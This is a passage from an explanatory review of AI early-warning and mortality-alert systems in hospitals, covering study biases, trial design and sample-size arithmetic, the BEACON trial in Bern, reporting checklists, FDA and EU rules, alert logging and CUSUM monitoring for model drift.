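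**RWJBarnabas Health**, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses an AI alert that automatically calls the rapid response team, clinicians who go to patients outside the ICU who are getting worse. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarizes an evaluation of the alert by Nahass and colleagues. The automatic calls were associated with fewer deaths among inpatients and more visits by the team.

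Visits rose partly because the software makes the calls. Automatic calls prevent staff from overlooking or dismissing an alert, but each false alert takes up a whole team's time. The study wasn't randomized, so differences in patients, staffing or other care could explain part or all of the fall in deaths.

**A pilot at an Indiana hospital** showed doctors a predicted risk of death for patients who had transferred from elsewhere, to prompt conversations about the goals of care rather than to prevent deaths. *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* compares 42 patients from August 2021 to January 2022 with 42 from the month before. For each patient in the later group, the doctor received a message with the risk on the second day of the stay and had to answer several questions, including whether they planned a goals-of-care conversation or a palliative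 care consultation.

Doctors planned a conversation for nine patients in the alert group and four in the earlier group. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001, but these counts give about 0.13, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Seven patients in the alert group and two in the earlier group had the conversation within 72 hours, but on average the conversations took place on about the third day in both groups. Nine patients in the alert group and 12 in the earlier group died, a difference that could also be due to chance.

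The main bias is in how the pilot measured plans. Doctors in the alert group had to say whether they planned a conversation, while the researchers identified the earlier patients afterward from their records. The question may have prompted some doctors to make a plan, even without the risk estimate. Patients who went straight to the ICU weren't eligible, so the pilot can't show how ICU staff would respond to the alerts.

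### Comparing patients by whether staff responded

A study on general wards in South Korea reported larger effects, but it compared groups that would have differed even if the alerts did nothing. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed 35,627 admissions to one hospital in 2023. The model, DeepCARS, uses four vital signs to estimate the risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. It triggered an alert in 2,906 admissions. Staff could reassess the patient's treatment after an alert but didn't have to.

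In 1,409 of these admissions, someone reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours of the first alert. Park and colleagues compared them with the 1,497 in which nobody did. Cardiac arrests on the ward occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second, and the death rates were 1.70% and 2.74%. After adjustment, the risk of cardiac arrest was 46% lower and the risk of death 35% lower in the group with a response.

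Both groups had alerts, so the study can't show what would have happened without them. At best, it shows the effect of responding to an alert. Even that is uncertain, because the hospital's rapid response team worked only from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays. Many patients in the group without a response were admitted outside those hours, when fewer staff were available to prevent a cardiac arrest. The analysis adjusted for the day of the week but not the time of day.

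The timing of responses creates another bias. Suppose 1,000 patients trigger an alert, and 20 of them will have a cardiac arrest whatever staff do. Staff would respond to half of the patients, always after 12 hours, and never to the other half. If each half includes ten of the arrests, and five of those ten happen in the first 12 hours, then five patients have an arrest before their response arrives. They end up in the group without a response:

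| | Response within 24 hours | No response |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 495 | 505 |
| Cardiac arrests | 5 | 15 |
| Share with an arrest | 1.0% | 3.0% |

In this example, the response seems to prevent two thirds of arrests, although it prevents none. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because patients must get through the waiting period without an arrest to be counted in the response group. Park and colleagues' survival curves start at the response for patients who got one and at the alert for the others, so they leave out the time that patients spent waiting for a response. The bias in the study may be smaller than in this example if most responses came quickly, or if the hospital counted emergency treatment for an arrest as a response.

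Other evidence from the study is also ambiguous. Patients who waited 20 to 24 hours for a response had bad outcomes ten times as often as those who waited less than four hours. The delay may have harmed them, but staff who responded that late may have been reacting to a new crisis. However, patients who got a response had slightly worse ward scores at the time of the alert than those who didn't, so they weren't healthier in every way.

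Park and colleagues also calculated that an unmeasured factor linked to both a missing response and cardiac arrest by a ratio of about 1.5 could make the reduction in arrests statistically insignificant. Night-time staffing could plausibly be such a factor. A randomized trial of DeepCARS at several hospitals is under way and should give a clearer answer.

### Why the results differ

An alert has to do three things to prevent a death: reach staff in time, lead to care that the patient wouldn't otherwise have had, and lead to care that works. The share of deaths it prevents is roughly the product of three fractions:

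deaths prevented / all deaths = share flagged in time × share of those whose care changes × share of those whom the change saves

If a model flags in time 60% of the patients who would otherwise die, care changes for 25% of those patients, and the change saves 20% of them, the system prevents 3% of deaths. A better model can raise only the percentage flagged in time. In MARS-ED, the percentage of flagged patients whose care changed was close to zero, so the score's high AUROC made no difference to patient outcomes.

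The formula also helps check surprising results. CONCERN reported a 36% lower hazard of death. If the model flagged 60% of the deaths, the changes in care would have had to save about 60% of those patients. That is hard to believe, which is a reason to suspect that the way the trial counted deaths exaggerated the benefit. By the same calculation, the alerts in the San Francisco trial would have had to save nearly everyone they flagged. In the ECG trial, the 31% reduction among flagged patients is the product of the formula's last two fractions. For instance, doctors could have changed the care of 60% of those who would have died and saved half of them, which is still a large effect.

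The table compares the randomized trials in adults.

| | Setting | Event | How staff learned of it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | ICUs | Severe sepsis | Phone call to the charge nurse | Fewer deaths, very small trial |
| CONCERN | Mostly wards, some ICUs | Any deterioration | Colored icon | Fewer counted deaths |
| MARS-ED | Emergency department | Death within 31 days | Score shown after the plan | No difference |
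| ECG trial | Hospital patients | Death | Message to the doctor | Fewer deaths |
| University of Virginia | Heart ward | Several emergencies | Display | No difference |
| Wilson and colleagues | Six hospitals | Kidney injury | Pop-up with suggested orders | No difference overall, more deaths at two hospitals |

**The predicted event and its treatment.** Sepsis and infection have the clearest treatments of the predicted events, and both ICU trials that reported fewer deaths, one in San Francisco and one in newborn babies, concerned one of these conditions. Kidney injury has fewer treatments that work quickly. A mortality alert doesn't indicate a particular treatment, so it may be better suited to prompting conversations with patients, which don't depend on finding a cure. In a US study by Manz and colleagues, cited in the 2026 review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*,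 prompts from a machine learning model raised the share of patients with a recorded conversation about serious illness from 3.4% to 13.5%.

**Whether staff have to respond.** The same review finds better results when hospitals build AI into their working procedures than when they add passive alerts. In one US study of decision support for pneumonia, it reports 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. The trials in the table don't consistently show this pattern. CONCERN used a passive icon with no required response and reported fewer deaths, but the University of Virginia trial, which also had no rules for responding, found no benefit. Requiring a response also helps only when the required action is the right one.

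Park and colleagues note that deaths and ICU transfers didn't improve at Duke University, where ward nurses ignored most of the NEWS-based alerts. They contrast this with a 2020 study by Escobar and colleagues, in which remote nurses reviewed alerts before they reached the ward, and deaths fell. The remote nurses may have made each alert more credible, but the hospitals also had extra staff, so the model's effect is hard to separate from the effect of having more people look after patients.

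An alert system that prevents 3% of deaths would save about one patient in 3,300 on a ward where 1% die, and about one in 400 in an ICU where 8% die. The relative effect is probably smaller in an ICU, where patients already get most of the available treatments. But even if it were half as large, the alerts would still save about four times as many lives per 1,000 patients as on the ward.

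## How evaluations are designed, reported and regulated

Detecting an effect on deaths takes a large trial, so developers usually try to answer smaller questions first.

| Stage | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The model scores live patients, but staff don't see the output | How accurate is it on live data, and how many alerts would it send? |
| Small supervised use | A few staff see the alerts while the project team follows each case | Do staff understand the alerts, and what do they do about them? |
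| Randomized trial | Chance decides which patients or units have the alerts | Do the alerts make patients better or worse off? |
| Continued monitoring | The hospital records scores, responses and outcomes after launch | Does the system still work as it did in the trial? |

Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. The MARS-ED score ranked patients well, but doctors who saw it changed almost no treatment plans. Supervised use involves too few patients to measure an effect on deaths, but it can expose problems that a silent trial can't, such as the frequent first-hour alerts that doctors in Bern complained about. The team should decide in advance when to stop, for example if alerts reach a certain number per shift.

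The Bern researchers compared their models with clinicians before starting their randomized study. They had expected the two to be about equally accurate, according to ETH Zurich's *Assessment of Organ Failure Risk Predictions in ICU (AI4ICU-Obs)*, but the models did better in the early results.

### Why trials often randomize units

A trial can randomize individual patients, but the same ICU nurse may then care for patients in both groups, which makes the groups harder to compare, as it would with a holdout group. If the alerts cause alarm fatigue, staff will also respond more slowly to everyone in the unit, and comparing the two groups won't reveal that harm. Many researchers therefore randomize whole units, called clusters.

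In a parallel trial, some units have the alerts throughout and the others never do. *Multicomponent family support intervention in intensive care unit* (Jeitziner, Verweij and colleagues) describes a parallel trial of a family support program, with eight ICUs offering the program and eight giving usual care. The design is simple, but with so few units, one unusually good ICU can distort the result.

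In a stepped-wedge trial, every unit starts without the intervention and adopts it at a randomly chosen time. Spies, Paul and colleagues (2023) used this design to test a telemedicine program in 12 clusters of ICUs in and around Berlin. The design suits a hospital group that plans to install a system everywhere but can't do so at once. Its weakness is that patients with the intervention mostly come later than those without it. If a bad influenza season ends halfway through, deaths will fall for reasons unrelated to the alerts, so the analysis has to adjust for time.

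In a crossover trial, each unit spends some periods with the alerts and some without. Comparing each unit with itself removes the effect of lasting differences in staff and patients between units. However, what staff learned from the alerts can still affect the care they give after the hospital turns the alerts off.

### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose 15% of ICU patients die under usual care, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 13%. With the usual 5% limit on false positives, the number of patients needed in each group is:

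n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.15 and p₂ = 0.13, the formula gives about 4,700 patients per group. Because it divides by the square of the difference, smaller effects need far larger trials. An alert system that prevented 3% of deaths would lower the rate from 15% to 14.55%, and detecting that would take about 97,500 patients per group.

These figures assume that researchers randomize individual patients. Patients in the same unit share staff and routines, so each additional one adds less information than a patient from another unit would. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more alike than patients in different units to 1 for identical outcomes. With m patients per unit, a parallel trial has to be larger by this factor:

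1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For 200 patients per unit and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is 2.99, so each group needs about 14,000 patients, or 71 units. Recruiting for longer reduces the number of units needed, but even with unlimited patients per unit, the trial would need at least 48 units per group. CONCERN, the largest trial of alerts described earlier, had 37 units per group.

A crossover trial can be much smaller. If patients treated in the same unit in different periods have a correlation of 0.008, and each unit treats 200 patients per period, the factor falls to 1.39. Each group then needs about 6,600 patients, which 33 units could supply if each spent one period with the alerts and one without. This reduction depends on units staying much the same from one period to the next.

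### Composite outcomes and the win ratio

Researchers can also reduce the size of a trial by counting other outcomes as well as deaths. If 30% of patients either die or develop a new organ failure, and the alerts cut that to 26% (the same relative reduction as from 15% to 13%), the trial needs only about 2,000 patients per group before any adjustment for clustering. But such a composite outcome gives a death the same weight as an organ failure from which the patient recovers.

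To calculate a win ratio, researchers first rank the outcomes by importance. They then pair every patient in the alert group with every patient in the control group. If only one of the two survives, that patient wins. If both survive or both die, the researchers compare the next outcome, such as the number of failed organs. The win ratio is the number of pairs the alert group won divided by the number it lost, so a value above 1 means the alert group did better.

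The table shows two invented trials with 100 patients in each group, and therefore 10,000 pairs.

| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths with alerts | 13 | 15 |
| Deaths without alerts | 15 | 13 |
| Pairs won on survival | 1,305 | 1,105 |
| Pairs lost on survival | 1,105 | 1,305 |
| Pairs won on organ failure | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| Pairs lost on organ failure | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| Pairs tied on both | 3,590 | 3,590 |
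| Win ratio | 1.06 | 1.13 |

The alerts look better in trial B, although more patients died in the group that had them. Survival comes first in the ranking, but it decides only about a quarter of the pairs, because most patients in both groups live. A report should therefore give the results for each outcome separately as well as the win ratio.

### The registered trial in Bern

ETH Zurich's *ICU Background Early Awareness for Critical deterioratiON (BEACON)*, registered as NCT07119411, is one of the few trials of an AI warning system inside adult ICUs. The system warns of organ failure rather than death. The trial plans to include 1,962 patients at Bern's university hospital, which has two ICUs, each divided into two sub-units. It randomly picks which sub-unit in each ICU starts with BEACON's scores, and the sub-units later swap. To reduce carryover, it enrolls nobody for two weeks around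 each swap. It stops following patients who are still in a sub-unit at the swap or who move to another one.

The main outcome is a win ratio that compares patients with similar APACHE scores. Patients are compared first on survival to 28 days, then on how many of five organ systems newly reach three points on the SOFA scale, and then on the sum of their worst circulation and lung scores. Deaths at 28 days are also a separate secondary outcome, so readers will be able to check for a result like trial B's.

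The trial is too small to detect a modest effect on deaths. With 981 patients per group and a death rate of 15%, it could reliably detect only a fall to about 11%, even ignoring clustering. There are only four ways to assign the starting sub-units, so chance differences between them could affect the results, although the crossover reduces this problem. Stopping follow-up at a swap or transfer mainly affects patients with long stays, who are often the sickest.

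The organ scores depend partly on treatment. The original SOFA gives at least three points for any dose of noradrenaline. If an alert leads a doctor to start the drug earlier, the patient's score can get worse even if the drug helps.

The trial's most recent status, from ETH Zurich, is "recruiting", with a start date of December 1, 2025. An earlier version of the entry listed a start date of August 2025 and a planned end to data collection for the main outcome in May 2027. The study is still registered as observational, a label normally used when researchers don't assign the intervention. A registry search limited to interventional studies will therefore miss it.

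### What reports should contain

Researchers have agreed on checklists for different kinds of study. Three of the four below guide how studies are reported, and the fourth, PROBAST+AI, helps readers judge a study.

| | Kind of study | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Development or testing of a prediction model | Source of the data, definition of the outcome, sample size, missing data, full description of the model, accuracy including calibration, and attention to fairness |
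| PROBAST+AI | Assessment of such studies by readers | Judgments about whether the patients, inputs, outcome and analysis could bias the results, and whether the study fits the reader's setting |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use with real patients | Who used the system and how it fitted their work, how often they followed it, errors and harms, and any changes to the system during the study |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomized trial | Version of the algorithm, handling of poor or missing inputs, skills users needed, how the output affected decisions, and analysis of errors |

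These checklists work only if researchers follow them and journals require them to. Munoz and colleagues used CONSORT-AI to assess the ten randomized trials in their review. The trial reports often gave incomplete information about where the training data came from, which version of the algorithm was used, and how staff interacted with it.

Each of these gaps makes a result harder to use. If a report doesn't give the source of the data, a hospital can't tell whether the model was trained on patients like its own. If it doesn't give the version, the hospital can't tell whether the product on sale is the one used in the trial. The two versions of Epic's sepsis model show how much the version can matter. The version can also change during a study. Bern stopped sending first-hour alerts based on a log that ran into February 2026, after the trial's registered start, so patients in the alert group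 may not all have had the same system. If a report doesn't describe how staff used the output, readers can't tell whether a trial failed because the model was poor or because doctors saw the score too late.

Reports should also count harms, including some that don't appear in a comparison of death rates:

- **Missed events.** The report should give the number of patients who deteriorated without an alert, and how long staff took to respond to them in each group. A slower response in the alert group would suggest that low scores had falsely reassured staff.
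- **Alert burden.** This means all alerts per patient-day, including repeats, and the time staff spent checking them. Response times to ordinary monitor alarms would show whether the new alerts drew attention away from them.
- **Unnecessary treatment.** Examples are antibiotics for patients who turn out to have no infection, extra blood tests, and fluids that a patient didn't need. The control group shows how much of this would have happened anyway.
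- **Changes in limits on care.** The report should say how many patients in each group had a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order, and when. It should count all deaths regardless of these orders, which CONCERN's main analysis did not.

The last of these is the most specific to mortality alerts and the hardest to interpret. An earlier order may reflect a good conversation about what the patient wanted, or a doctor giving up because of the predicted risk. Reviewers could judge which explanation fits by reading a sample of the records without knowing which group each patient was in.

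### US rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets them:

1. The software doesn't analyze medical images, signals, or patterns of repeated measurements from a monitoring device.
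2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently.

An ICU mortality alert will usually fail the fourth criterion because the FDA considers a clinician facing an urgent decision unlikely to have time to review how the software reached its output. The FDA also expects urgency to increase automation bias, meaning over-reliance on the software, which includes failing to act because no alert came.

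The FDA gives two examples of software that predicts death. It doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates the risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, if doctors use the estimate for planning. Software that predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care, remains a regulated device. A daily estimate of the risk of death within 48 hours that staff use only to plan family meetings falls somewhere between these examples.

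An alert may also fail the first criterion. In the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) describe software that reads hourly oxygen and heart-rate values from a patient's record and warns of deterioration. They count those values as a pattern. They also explain that the FDA no longer considers time-critical decisions under the third criterion but still considers them under the fourth, so the 2026 revision does not exempt urgent alerts from regulation. Developers of regulated software may need FDA clearance or approval before they sell it.

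The guidance also lists what software should disclose to clinicians in order to meet the fourth criterion:

- the intended users and patients
- the inputs it needs and how good those data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, including groups of patients for whom accuracy is untested or varies widely
- anything unusual about the current patient's data, such as missing or corrupted values

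The last item would have helped in Bern, where old lactate results lowered the risk score without staff being told. But these are recommendations for software that seeks the exemption, and an urgent alert can't qualify for it through disclosure alone. A separate federal rule from 2024 required developers of certified health-record software to give users standard information about the predictive models they supplied. In late 2025, the government proposed dropping that requirement, so a hospital would be wise to write the disclosures it wants into its contract.

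### EU rules

In the European Union, two laws apply to most software of this kind. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already requires an independent body to assess all but the lowest-risk devices. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes any AI medical device that needs such an assessment. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* lists the duties, including risk management, checks on training data, human oversight, logging, and monitoring after the product goes on sale. Developers will also have to give hospitals instructions that state the system's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks.

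An amendment published on July 24, 2026, postponed these duties for medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a developer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before that date may keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This could discourage developers from retraining a model that has become less accurate, if regulators treat retraining as a significant change. Hospitals and developers must already support their staff in learning how to use AI, although the law sets no particular level of knowledge.

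One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard on quality management in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

The rules may change again before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed an MDR revision that would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. The Parliament's health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks. Redacción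 Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026. EU governments also have to agree before the revision becomes law.

### Logging each alert

A hospital can't monitor a system after launch unless it keeps a record of what the system did. Ordinary health-record logs show who opened a patient's file, but not how a model was used. Noori and colleagues propose a standard format called MedLog, with one record for each time a model runs. The table applies MedLog's nine fields to a mortality alert.

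| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Header | Time of the score and time the software retrieved the data |
| Model | Name and exact version |
| User | The scheduled program that ran the model, and the doctor who received the alert |
| Target | The patient's identifier |
| Inputs | Blood pressure, noradrenaline dose, and a lactate from the previous morning |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Which inputs raised the score most |
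| Outputs | A 12% risk of death within 48 hours, and whether this triggered an alert |
| Outcomes | A new lactate test an hour later, and whether the patient survived |
| Feedback | "Already aware, dose increased at 2 a.m." |

The software creates the record when a run starts and adds to it later, so even a failed run has a record. The hospital can add the outcome days afterward and note how strong the link is between an alert and what followed.

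In the small tetanus study in Vietnam, clinicians commented on 1,105 of the 3,406 logged predictions. For one patient, they dismissed or doubted five alerts in the six hours before the disease became severe. If the log had recorded only clinicians' immediate judgments, these alerts would have looked like errors. Clinicians were also more likely to ignore alerts about the sickest patients, perhaps because they already knew how ill those patients were.

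Logs can become very large. BEACON produced 223,840 records for 212 admissions, more than 1,000 per admission. Noori and colleagues suggest that hospitals keep full details during a pilot and after major updates, and at other times keep only a sample or the high-risk cases. A hospital that does this should still keep some records of low scores, or it won't be able to investigate missed events. The records also identify patients and staff, so they need the same protection as other health data. Nurses may be less candid in their feedback if they expect managers to use it against them.

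### Detecting change after launch

A hospital could check whether a model has become less accurate by comparing actual and predicted deaths every month. In a unit with 1,000 admissions a year and a death rate of 12%, chance alone typically moves the monthly death rate by about 3.5 percentage points. The hospital would therefore raise many false alarms if it issued a warning after every bad month, but it could miss a lasting change if it waited for one extreme month.

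A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small differences over time:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this month's gap − allowance)

A hospital can check whether a model underestimates the risk of death by keeping a running total. Each month, it takes the gap between the actual and predicted death rates (actual minus predicted), subtracts an allowance so that ordinary variation doesn't build up, and adds the result to the total. It investigates when the total passes a limit. Suppose the allowance is 2 percentage points, the limit is 14, and the gaps in five successive months are 5, 3, 7, 6 and 5 points. The total rises to 3, 4, 9, 13 and then 16, which triggers a warning in the fifth month, although no single month was extreme. To detect overestimated risk as well, the hospital needs a second total with the gap reversed.

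Five months is a long time for a unit to use a model that underestimates the risk of death. A lower limit would give an earlier warning but more false ones, and a small unit will always be slow to detect a change in deaths. Checking the model's inputs is much faster. If the share of patients with a lactate result less than 12 hours old falls by half overnight, the hospital can find out the next morning, before it could detect a change in deaths.

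A CUSUM warning also doesn't identify the cause. More deaths than predicted could result from sicker patients, worse care, a broken data feed or a faulty software update, while fewer could mean that the alerts are working. Staff can narrow down the cause by checking the log for a new version, a missing input or a different mix of patients at the time the change began. In New York, Noori and colleagues compared weather records with the log of a model that predicts missed appointments, and found that the model's AUROC fell by up to 0.084 during severe weather. An ICU could compare its own log with the dates of staff shortages, new treatment protocols or changes of laboratory equipment. It also needs to decide in advance who investigates a CUSUM warning and who has the authority to turn the alerts off.
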